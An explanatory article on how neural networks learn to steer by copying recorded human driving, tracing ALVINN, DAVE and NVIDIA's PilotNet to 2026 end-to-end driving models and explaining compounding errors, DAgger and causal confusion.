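# Networks that learn to steer from human driving, and what saliency maps show about the features they rely on

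## Learning to drive by copying recorded human driving

A neural network can learn to steer a car from recordings of people driving. The network is a mathematical function that turns a camera image into a steering command, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers record a human driver, pair each camera image with the steering angle the driver held at that moment, and adjust the weights until the network's commands come close to the driver's. They don't write rules for it about lanes, kerbs or other cars. This method is called behavioural cloning, and the recording is called a driving log. A network that computes the steering command directly from the pixels, with no hand-designed stages in between, is called an end-to-end network.

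The older approach splits driving into separate stages. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the final report on an early driving robot, lists the usual stages as cleaning up the image, extracting the three-dimensional scene, detecting objects and planning a path, each built and tuned by hand. To find out whether such a car uses lane markings, one can look for a lane-marking detector, but an end-to-end network has no such separate part. The best-known end-to-end network, PilotNet, comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose engineers also built saliency maps for it, which highlight the image regions said to matter most to the steering. The network may or may not really use those regions, and testing this takes some knowledge of how copying human driving works.

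### The training objective

Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples that come with the right answer attached. Here the right answer is whatever the human did. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as a sum over the log, which in its simplest form is:

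minimise over θ: Σᵢ loss( π(imageᵢ; θ), actionᵢ )

Here π is the policy, the rule that turns an image into an action, and θ is the set of all the network's weights. The loss measures how far the network's action is from the human's. Codevilla and colleagues also give their network the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right", because an image of a junction doesn't show which way the car should go.

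A common loss for steering is the squared difference between the network's output and the driver's recorded command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), the first PilotNet paper, expresses this command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres and left turns are negative. A straight road then gives zero, whereas r would be infinite. Suppose one frame shows a left-hand bend that the driver took at a radius of 50 metres, so the target is −0.020. The untrained network outputs −0.014, a radius of about 71 metres, which is too wide. The difference is 0.006 and its square is 0.000036. The training algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the squared difference, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next output for this frame might be −0.0145. The same weights are also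 used for straight roads and right-hand bends, so a change that helps on one frame can hurt on another, and training tends towards the weights that give the smallest total loss across all frames.

The sum has no term that refers to roads, so the network can lower it by using any property of the images that helps predict the driver's action, whether or not the driver paid attention to that property.

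### Layers, filters and feature maps

A network consists of simple nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In a fully connected layer, every node takes input from every node in the previous layer. This arrangement is general but requires many weights. Connecting a small image of 14 × 14 pixels to 12 × 12 nodes would take 28,224 separate weights, and the more weights a network has, the more data it needs to avoid memorising the training examples.

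A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights. Each node takes input only from a small patch of the image, and all the nodes share one set of weights, called a filter. In Net-Scale Technologies' example, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the same 14 × 14 image feeds 12 × 12 nodes through 1,296 connections but only nine weights. A filter with negative weights in its left column and positive ones in its right column gives a high value wherever dark pixels lie to the left of bright ones, as they do along the left side of a white lane line. Applying the filter at every position produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows how strongly the pattern is present at each place. A layer usually has many filters, each with its own feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it can respond to combinations such as a line with a kerb beside it.

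A steering network ends with a few fully connected layers that turn the last feature maps into a command. Bojarski and colleagues designed theirs to act as a steering controller, but they add that because the whole network is trained at once, there is no clear division between the parts that extract features and the parts that steer.

### ALVINN and DAVE

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. *ALVINN*, by its designer, Dean Pomerleau, describes a fully connected network that is tiny by present standards. Its inputs were a video image of 30 × 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder and one extra signal for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, the nodes between input and output, though *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*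 (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at 30. Each of the 45 output units represented one curvature, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curvature of the most active unit.

Pomerleau trained this first ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct curvature, rather than on human driving. On new images of the same kind, it came within two units of the right answer about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

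A later version of the network was the first to learn from a human driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image and the person's steering direction. The network had only five hidden units and used no range finder. After about five minutes of training, it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. It drove on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined highway, with separate training for each.

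When the network trained on live human driving, a long straight stretch gave it hundreds of nearly identical images, and it lost what it had learned about curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced fifteen at a time, mostly those the network already handled best.

ALVINN also gave an early sign that the training data determine which features a network learns to use. When all the training roads had the same width, the hidden units typically became filters for whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to a single road edge. On a lined highway, units responded to the yellow centre line and the white line on the right. The task was road following in every case, so no one could have predicted a network's features from the task alone.

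DAVE, the DARPA Autonomous Vehicle, followed in 2003 and 2004, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It was a radio-controlled truck about 50 centimetres long with two cameras. Drivers steered it by joystick through parks, back yards and construction sites, going straight until an obstacle came near and then turning to avoid it. They tried to turn at about the same distance each time, since inconsistent examples would have given the network conflicting targets. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on 95,000 pairs of left and right images. Its 3.15 million connections shared about 72,000 adjustable weights.

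DAVE could steer around obstacles it had never encountered, but Bojarski and colleagues reported that it averaged only about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. According to the 2020 history, the truck also seemed to drive towards the sun when it was low and in view, although nobody had deliberately trained it to do so. Two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in 2015 and started the work that became PilotNet.

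### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers can test a cloned network in two ways. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded images and compares its commands with the human's. The network's commands don't affect the next image, which comes from the recording of the human's drive. In a closed-loop test, the network drives on a road or in a simulator, so its commands do affect the next image.

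A network's error on recorded frames can be a poor guide to how well it drives. When steering was classed as left, straight or right, DAVE's differed from the human's on 35.8% of recorded frames that it had not trained on. LeCun and colleagues argue that this figure understates how well the truck drove. Passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right, and turning half a second before the human did counts as an error in several consecutive frames. They considered test drives over representative ground the best measure.

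Open-loop scores can also make a network seem to drive better than it does. A network whose commands are always 0.0005 too far to the left, in the 1/r units used above, has a squared error of 0.00000025, less than a hundredth of the error in the worked example. But on a straight road, a car with that bias is 90 centimetres off its line after 60 metres if nothing corrects it. Codevilla and colleagues note that networks that do well on recorded datasets do not necessarily drive well, so they test in a simulator and count a drive as a success only if the car reaches its goal in time without hitting anything.

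### What it means for a network to rely on a feature

Neither kind of test shows which features of the image the network relied on to produce the command. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's output.

A network trained to copy a driver may rely on different features from the ones the driver responded to. Suppose the driver in the log brakes for pedestrians at a crossing, and the car in front usually brakes too. The network may have learned to rely on the pedestrians, the brake lights ahead, or both, because either one predicts the braking in the log. Causal confusion occurs when the network relies on something that merely accompanied the human's action instead of on its cause. Detecting it requires changing the image and seeing how the network responds, because the driver's reasons for braking don't show which features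 the network uses.

Pomerleau ran a test of this sort on ALVINN by replacing the range-finder input with a constant image that contained no obstacles. As far as he could tell, the van drove no worse. Yet the weights from the range finder, though small, made sense. Obstacles in the road position that a hidden unit represented lowered the unit's activity, and obstacles to either side raised it. These weights suggested that the network used the range finder to help choose its direction, and Pomerleau says that it did contribute.

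Road following in those conditions therefore did not depend on the range finder, even though the weights looked sensible. This does not quite prove that the network ignored the range finder, because Pomerleau judged the driving and could have missed a small change in the commands. He also expected a different result off-road, where avoiding obstacles matters more. Such a test shows what a particular network relies on in a particular range of situations, and the result may not apply elsewhere.

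### Why small errors grow

Recordings of good human driving are incomplete as training data because a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane. The log therefore holds almost no images taken from the edge of the road with the car pointing at the ditch. When the network drives, it makes some small error and ends up slightly to one side. The view from there is a little unlike anything in the log, so the next command is likely to be a little worse, and the view after that is even less like the log. A gap between the situations in the training data and those the network meets when it drives is called distribution shift, and in behavioural cloning the network's own driving causes it.

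Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, limit how much worse the network can drive than the expert it copies. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, measured on the situations that the expert's driving produces. The network's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the network can make a mistake at any of the T steps, each time with probability ε, and in the worst case one mistake brings the maximum penalty on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

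One minute of driving at 30 frames a second has 1,800 steps, and 1,800 squared is 3.24 million.

| Error rate ε | Expected bad steps if errors stay isolated (Tε) | Worst case if errors compound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 3.24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018 | 32.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 | 324 |
| 1 in 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |

In the last row, the worst case is that every step in the minute is bad. At error rates above 1 in 1,800, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps in the drive. Few steering networks could be expected to match a human that closely, yet cars with steering networks stay on the road for much longer than a minute. The bound covers the worst possible problem, and ordinary roads are easier because a car slightly off-centre usually still has a clear view of the lane.

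The worst case can occur, though. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the program's own last prediction, so one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error happens to undo it. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1,800 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 144 expected mistakes, compared with 0.18 if each error affected only its own step.

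### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a network by ordinary cloning on an expert's drives. The network then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the existing data, trains a new network on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After some rounds, the data include the network's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

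The guarantee improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, plus a term that does not grow with the length of the drive. Here u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs a second to recover, u is 30 steps, and at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 the main term for the one-minute drive drops from 324 to 5.4. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, as it can beside a cliff, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The error rate now also covers the awkward situations that the networks' own driving led to, where matching the expert may well be harder than in the situations the expert's driving produces.

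Ross and colleagues tried the method on steering in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A simple linear controller received a shrunken game image and set the steering five times a second. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving brought no improvement, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. The gap in the data was even clearer in a second game, *Super Mario Bros.* The expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no example to follow when it was right against one, and it often stayed there.

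The method is awkward on a public road because a half-trained network has to drive the car into dangerous situations, and a person has to say how they would steer while the network is steering.

### When plain cloning is enough

Later theory has weakened the case against plain cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept Ross and Bagnell's inequality but study how many recorded drives a network needs to drive well. For a fixed number of drives, the older analysis gives a shortfall that grows with T². Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall can grow linearly with T, as under DAgger, if the network outputs probabilities over actions and trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low probability on the action the expert took.

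The argument is about whole drives rather than single steps. The network and the expert pass through the same situations until the first moment they would choose differently. The chance of any disagreement during a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, and moving from the expert's situations to the network's own adds no further error. Training on the logarithmic loss reduces this chance at a rate that need not worsen as drives get longer. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse, relative to the expert, on longer tasks.

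The result holds only under certain conditions, and human driving can violate several of them. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same weights at every step, as steering networks do. The expert must also always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary, the number of drives needed can again grow with the square of their length. The choices of DAVE's drivers did vary, since they might pass an obstacle on either side. A network that sees only a single forward image also cannot represent the policy of a driver who acts on a memory of what was in the mirror a moment ago.

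Steering raises a further problem because it is a continuous quantity. A network choosing among a few buttons can match the expert exactly most of the time, but in the sense these proofs require, a steering output of −0.0199 does not match a human's −0.0200 at all. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which small disturbances would die out if the system were left alone. The error still grows exponentially with the length of the task for any smooth policy that always gives the same action in the same state. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The reassuring theorem for cloning therefore cannot simply be applied to steering, although these problems are deliberately hard and nobody has shown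 that lane keeping is one of them.

The same work points to a solution that doesn't require going back to the expert. Plain cloning can avoid exponentially growing errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, which pushes the system off course so that the data include the expert's corrections. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially when the expert can recover from small disturbances. In one simulated running task, it did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Decades earlier, Pomerleau had achieved a similar spread for cars with less effort by shifting the recorded images sideways in software and altering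 the steering to match. NVIDIA used the same technique to build PilotNet's training data.

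## PilotNet: its data, network, training and road tests

PilotNet is a small convolutional network that NVIDIA trained to steer an ordinary car using the image from one forward-facing camera. In 2016 it controlled only the steering, while adaptive cruise control set the speed and a safety driver sat ready to take over. In their first paper, Bojarski and colleagues named the system DAVE-2 after the DAVE truck.

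### Recording and selecting the data

The data-collection cars carried three cameras behind the windscreen, on the left, centre and right. A computer recorded all three together with the driver's steering angle, read from the car's internal data network. By 28 March 2016 the drivers had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, with some on highways in four other states. The recordings included fog, snow, rain, night driving and glare from a low sun. The engineers asked the drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise to drive as they usually did.

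The label for each image was 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius. The radius itself is infinite on a straight road and can differ hugely between two nearly straight ones. A slight left-hand bend with a radius of 10,000 metres has r = −10,000, and an equally slight right-hand bend has r = +10,000. The steering wheel hardly moves between the two, yet the squared difference is 400 million. Their values of 1/r are −0.0001 and +0.0001, which are almost the same. The turning radius describes the car's path rather than the angle of its steering wheel, so the labels don't depend on the geometry of a particular car.

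The engineers tagged the recorded video by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, and trained only on stretches where the driver was staying in a lane. They sampled ten frames a second, because frames closer together are nearly identical. At that rate, 72 hours of video would give at most 2.6 million frames per camera, including the lane changes and turns they discarded. They also raised the proportion of frames that showed curves, because most road is close to straight and a network that always outputs zero would have a low average error on it.

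Because of this selection, PilotNet had no training examples of changing lanes or turning at a junction. It also had no input for telling it to do either, so a person had to handle both.

### Images of a car off course

Recordings of good driving contain few images of a car off course, so the engineers added some. The left and right cameras supplied two real off-centre views. Software created all other shifts, and every rotation, by warping the image from the nearest camera to approximate the view from the new position or angle.

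An exact warp would require the distance to every point in the scene, which a single camera doesn't measure. Bojarski and colleagues therefore assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and that everything above it is infinitely far away. With a level camera at height h above the road, the distance then drops out of the calculation. A point on the ground appears lower in the image the closer it is, and it also moves further sideways when the camera shifts. If the camera shifts by s metres, a ground point v rows below the horizon moves by

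columns moved = v × s / h

If a camera 1.5 metres above the road shifts half a metre sideways, a patch of road 30 pixel rows below the horizon moves 10 columns in the image, and a patch 3 rows below the horizon moves one column. Rotation is simpler because turning the camera slightly moves all the pixels sideways by about the same amount.

The assumption fails for anything that rises above the road. All parts of a utility pole are at about the same distance from the camera, so if its base is 30 rows below the horizon, the whole pole should move 10 columns. But the warp moves the base by 10 columns, a point halfway up to the horizon by 5, and the part above the horizon not at all, so the pole leans. Cars, trees and buildings are distorted in the same way. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues wrote that these distortions caused no great problem for training, but they later had to revise that judgement.

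The rotated images were essential. In their 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues describe tests on a Husky, a wheeled robot they used before they had a car that a computer could steer. A network trained with only shifted images kept the robot on a bicycle path for a few tens of metres before it drifted off. The engineers suspected that the network could correct a sideways error but not a wrong heading. When they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

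The engineers labelled each warped image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading in two seconds. They didn't specify the shape of the return path, but a simple S-curve illustrates the numbers. Suppose the car is half a metre too far right on a straight road at 72 km/h. It covers 40 metres in two seconds, so it can return by turning left for 20 metres and then right for 20 metres, both at a radius of 800 metres. The label is then −0.00125. At half the speed, the car has only 20 metres in which to return, so the radius shrinks to 200 metres and the label becomes −0.005. PilotNet received a single still image and no speed measurement, so it could only allow for this difference through visual cues that correlate with speed, such as the type of road.

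The software drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation the engineers had measured in human drivers. The 2020 history gives drivers' typical deviation from the lane centre as about 20 centimetres. If that also held for the 2016 drivers, about one image in twenty showed the car more than 80 centimetres off centre.

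### The network, layer by layer

The network receives the part of the camera image below the horizon, shrunk to 66 × 200 pixels and split into three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The first layer rescales the pixel values and stays fixed during training. Five convolutional layers follow. The first three move 5 × 5 filters across their input two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the height and width at each layer. The feature maps in the first convolutional layer therefore measure 31 × 98. The last two convolutional layers apply 3 × 3 filters at every position. Bojarski and colleagues chose this arrangement by trying various configurations.

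The layer sizes below come from a diagram in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017), the paper that presented PilotNet's saliency maps. The parameter counts are calculated from those sizes. Each filter in the first layer has 5 × 5 × 3 weights and one bias, a constant added to the sum, for a total of 76 parameters. With 24 filters, the layer has 1,824 parameters. It reuses them at all 31 × 98 positions, which gives about 5.5 million connections.

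| Layer | Output size | Parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 planes of 66 × 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 (5 × 5) | 24 maps of 31 × 98 | 1,824 | 5,541,312 |
| Convolution 2 (5 × 5) | 36 maps of 14 × 47 | 21,636 | 14,236,488 |
| Convolution 3 (5 × 5) | 48 maps of 5 × 22 | 43,248 | 4,757,280 |
| Convolution 4 (3 × 3) | 64 maps of 3 × 20 | 27,712 | 1,662,720 |
| Convolution 5 (3 × 3) | 64 maps of 1 × 18 | 36,928 | 664,704 |
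| Fully connected 1 | 100 values | 115,300 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | 50 values | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | 10 values | 510 | 510 |
| Output | 1 value (1/r) | 11 | 11 |
| Total | | 252,219 | 26,983,375 |

The totals agree with the 250 thousand parameters and 27 million connections that Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2016. The fully connected layers, including the output, hold 120,871 parameters, 48% of the total, but account for less than half a percent of the connections. Nearly all of these parameters are in the first fully connected layer, which combines the last feature maps into 100 values. The fully connected layers have no image-like layout, and NVIDIA's saliency method, which multiplies averaged feature maps together, doesn't use them.

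The last feature maps are also coarse. They are one row high and 18 columns wide, so they record where something is from left to right but not how high it is in the image. Given the filter sizes, each of the 18 positions depends on a 61 × 61 pixel patch of the input, almost its full height and nearly a third of its width.

The label "1,164 neurons" in the published diagram is almost certainly a misprint, and it has misled people who tried to rebuild the network. It refers to the flattened feature maps, the single list of numbers that enters the first fully connected layer, but 64 maps of 1 × 18 give 1,152 numbers. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) treats 1,164 as an additional trained layer after the 1,152 values. That layer alone would add 1.3 million parameters and bring the network to about 1.6 million, more than six times the published count. The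 teaching code in MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab* feeds the flattened maps straight into the 100-neuron layer, which fits the published count.

### Simulated drives and road tests

Bojarski and colleagues tested each network in a simulator before testing it on the road. The simulator used about three hours and 100 miles of video recorded during human drives on highways, local roads and residential streets. It passed a frame to the network, calculated where the network's steering would have taken the car, and warped the next frame to match that position. The test was therefore closed-loop, although the simulator built its images with the same flat-ground warp as the training data.

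When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, the time a person needs to take control, re-centre the car and switch the system on again. They defined autonomy as the percentage of time left over:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100

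Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 1 − 60/600, or 90% autonomy. The formula makes frequent failures look mild. A car scores 90% even if the driver has to intervene once a minute, and 98% if the driver has to intervene every five minutes.

On the road, the engineers measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, New Jersey. If each takeover lasted the six seconds assumed in the simulator, the safety driver had to step in about once every five minutes.

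The car also drove 10 miles (16 kilometres) on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without any intervention. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 kilometres between interventions in the centre lane of that highway, according to the 2020 history. If interventions come at random at that rate, about one in five runs of this length will have none. The tests showed that fewer than a hundred hours of driving were enough to teach a network to follow many kinds of road, with steering as the only training signal, but not that it could drive safely without a person watching.

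For a public demonstration at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, the engineers recorded extra training data on the course during an unusually rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course, and the car no longer stayed in its lanes. The engineers retrained the network on site with the new lighting and objects, and it drove well for the rest of the event, with hundreds of passengers. PilotNet's steering had evidently depended on the light, and probably on the track's surroundings too. Because nobody changed the objects one at a time, we can't tell which of them mattered.

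### Changes up to 2020

By mid-2020, PilotNet had a different output, a larger network and different training labels. Bojarski and colleagues replaced the network's steering commands with a trajectory because the same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The trajectory was a list of 100 points in three dimensions, spaced one metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along it. A trajectory also shows where the car is about to go, and other software can check it against a map or a list of obstacles.

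The network produced seven trajectories at once. One kept to the lane, four covered the first and second halves of lane changes to the left and right, and two took the left or right branch where the road split. A navigation system picked one of them. The network also predicted the lane boundaries, even on roads with no painted lines.

A residual network replaced the plain stack of convolutional layers. Each block of layers in a residual network adds its result to its own input, so it has to learn only a correction. The last feature maps contained 10,240 numbers, which the next layer reduced to 256 values. That layer has about 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as the entire 2016 network. Training used millions of frames and took about two weeks. The recordings now came from a fleet of cars in the United States, Japan and Europe, each with 12 cameras plus radar and laser sensors, but PilotNet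 still used only a forward camera.

The engineers also changed the input image. At the earlier resolution, the full moon would have been only two pixels wide and a distant exit ramp was barely visible. The predicted path sometimes swerved just before an exit ramp. The engineers reshaped a trapezoid from the camera image into a rectangle, so that distant road received more pixels than the road just ahead. This doubled the horizontal resolution at the far edge and multiplied the vertical resolution there by eight, but required 70% more computation. The average distance between failures rose by half in simulation, and the swerving stopped in road tests.

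For the later PilotNet, human labellers marked the edges of the lane in the recorded video, and the network trained on the line midway between them instead of the driver's own path. NVIDIA made this change because networks trained on drivers' paths had learned to steer by distortions in the warped images. The later PilotNet was therefore not a pure case of behavioural cloning. People still drove the cars that recorded the images, but the target was where a labeller judged the middle of the lane to be. Labelling mistakes mattered a good deal. At one point, a small number of wrong labels made the predicted path jitter from frame to frame.

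Bojarski and colleagues reported that the best version of PilotNet could steer for an average of about 500 kilometres on highways, excluding places where they split or merge, before a person had to take over. They cautioned against comparing this figure with those of other systems because PilotNet used no radar, laser sensor or map. They also described a trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 kilometres, partly in heavy rain and at night, with one intervention on the highway. Their chart of progress over the years comes from the simulator, where a failure meant that a wheel touched the lane boundary. In simulation, the car kept to within about 20 centimetres of the lane centre on average, compared with about 34 for human drivers.

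These figures are now historical. Even in 2020, Bojarski and colleagues described PilotNet as a research system and wrote that production systems were far more complex. NVIDIA did include PilotNet in its software for car makers, where the *DriveWorks SDK Reference* documents it as a component that predicts paths for staying in a lane, changing lanes and taking forks.

### End-to-end driving in 2026

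NVIDIA's current driving model is Alpamayo 2 Super, which it announced in August 2026. According to NVIDIA, it has 34 billion parameters, about 135,000 times as many as the first PilotNet. It takes in text, the car's recent motion and video from up to seven cameras. It can return a future trajectory, a written explanation of the manoeuvre and answers to questions about the scene.

Most of the model, 32 billion parameters, is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The remaining 2 billion parameters make up the action expert, which produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the two work together in the Alpamayo family. The vision-language model first writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. The action expert then starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a series of accelerations and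 curvatures, from which software computes the trajectory. PilotNet also produced curvature, as 1/r, but the action expert produces it for a series of future moments and adds a command for speed.

Starting from noise solves a problem with PilotNet's training objective. With a squared loss and a single output, the output that minimizes the loss for a given image is the average of what drivers did. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into it. A model that starts from different noise each time can produce either path. Another solution is to propose many trajectories and have a second part of the network score them. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Like PilotNet, it uses only a front camera, but it also receives the car's past motion and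 the intended route.

Large models like Alpamayo 2 Super don't run in the car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* model card reports a peak of about 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip in a test with seven cameras. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud and that developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. An NVIDIA manager told an industry meeting in September 2026 that the in-car version would have about 2 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business Special's report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit* (2026). In that design, a conventional driving system also proposes a path, and another layer of software chooses between that path and the model's.

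Companies disagree about how much of the driving to leave to an end-to-end network. Wayve and Tesla have built their systems around one, according to TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026). Waymo also uses end-to-end learning but combines it with hand-written rules and maps, which it considers necessary for safety at scale. Its cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. Tesla uses only cameras, but Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough.

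The lab KE:SAI has published a camera-only network with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that it outperformed NVIDIA's larger Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 models in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator.

Most of these systems still begin by copying recorded drives. Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours of driving data, more than a thousand times PilotNet's 72 hours. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA probably selected those hours from over a million. To train the action expert, the algorithm mixes each recorded action with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise back to the action. This loss is more elaborate than PilotNet's, but it still treats the recorded action as the correct one.

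The training that comes afterwards has changed. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a score for the result, and training adjusts its weights to raise that score. NVIDIA trains Alpamayo 2 Super this way after the copying stage, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, a tool for doing so in a simulator where the model's own driving determines what comes next. This closed-loop training addresses the weakness that NVIDIA's warped images and DAgger's repeated labelling were meant to fix, because the network practises in the situations its own errors lead to. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, call imitation a "policy bootstrapper". In their view, it teaches a network normal driving well but can't by itself keep the network safe when conditions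 differ from the training data. They recommend reinforcement learning for refining a network rather than for teaching it to drive from scratch, because trial and error needs millions of interactions and is dangerous on real roads.

*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a driving network without using human trajectories as targets. Wang first trains a teacher by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, giving it information that a camera doesn't supply. A camera-only network then learns to copy the teacher's drives. On nuPlan, a set of driving tests built from real recordings, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human drives, with the help of a search over possible actions as it drove. Wang built the simulated traffic from real driving logs, so human driving still determines which situations the network trains on.

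Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested how six current models, including Alpamayo 2, respond to rare events. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into more than 4,000 real scenes, at a point that the recorded car reached within two seconds. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path had to come from the object. Most of the plans ended in a collision. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, four of the six models improved their rate of safe plans by less than one percentage point compared with plans made without the pedestrian in the image. The two Alpamayo models did better, but even in the best case, a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. Leaving out the scenes where even hard braking would have come too late barely changed the results.

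The Alpamayo models often mentioned the inserted pedestrian in their written reasoning and then planned a path that didn't avoid it. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise the hazard but haven't learned how to respond, because ordinary driving logs contain few examples of hard braking for a person in the road. To test this, they took one of the weaker models, ReCogDrive, and briefly retrained only the part that produces the trajectory, using scenes with inserted objects. It then braked far more often, including for kinds of object it had not trained on and in unedited real scenes, and its ordinary driving was hardly worse.

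## Why a cloned network can learn the wrong cue for steering or braking

A cloned network can fail even in situations that appear thousands of times in its training log, such as pulling away when a traffic light turns green. It fails because it has learned to predict the driver's action from a cue that merely accompanied the action. This is called causal confusion, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), who also call it causal misidentification.

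Causal confusion is easy to mistake for overfitting, but a causally confused network does well on both its training examples and other recordings of the same driver. An overfitted network does badly on the other recordings because it has memorised its training examples. More recordings would also fix a lack of data, but they may not fix causal confusion, because the wrong cue may be just as predictive in new recordings of the same kind.

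Distribution shift can cause even a network that uses sensible cues to fail. A network that has learned the wrong cue can drive well as long as that cue and the correct action occur together, but it fails when a shift separates them.

### The dashboard light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks that have the same design and learn from the same drives. Network A's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A mask covers the dashboard in network B's images. Both networks fit the recorded drives well, but only B drives well on the road. B brakes when there is a pedestrian ahead, while A brakes when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

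The training objective penalises this mistake very little. Suppose the log holds one minute of driving at ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the brake and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" then gives the wrong action on only two of the 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.7% of the time. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

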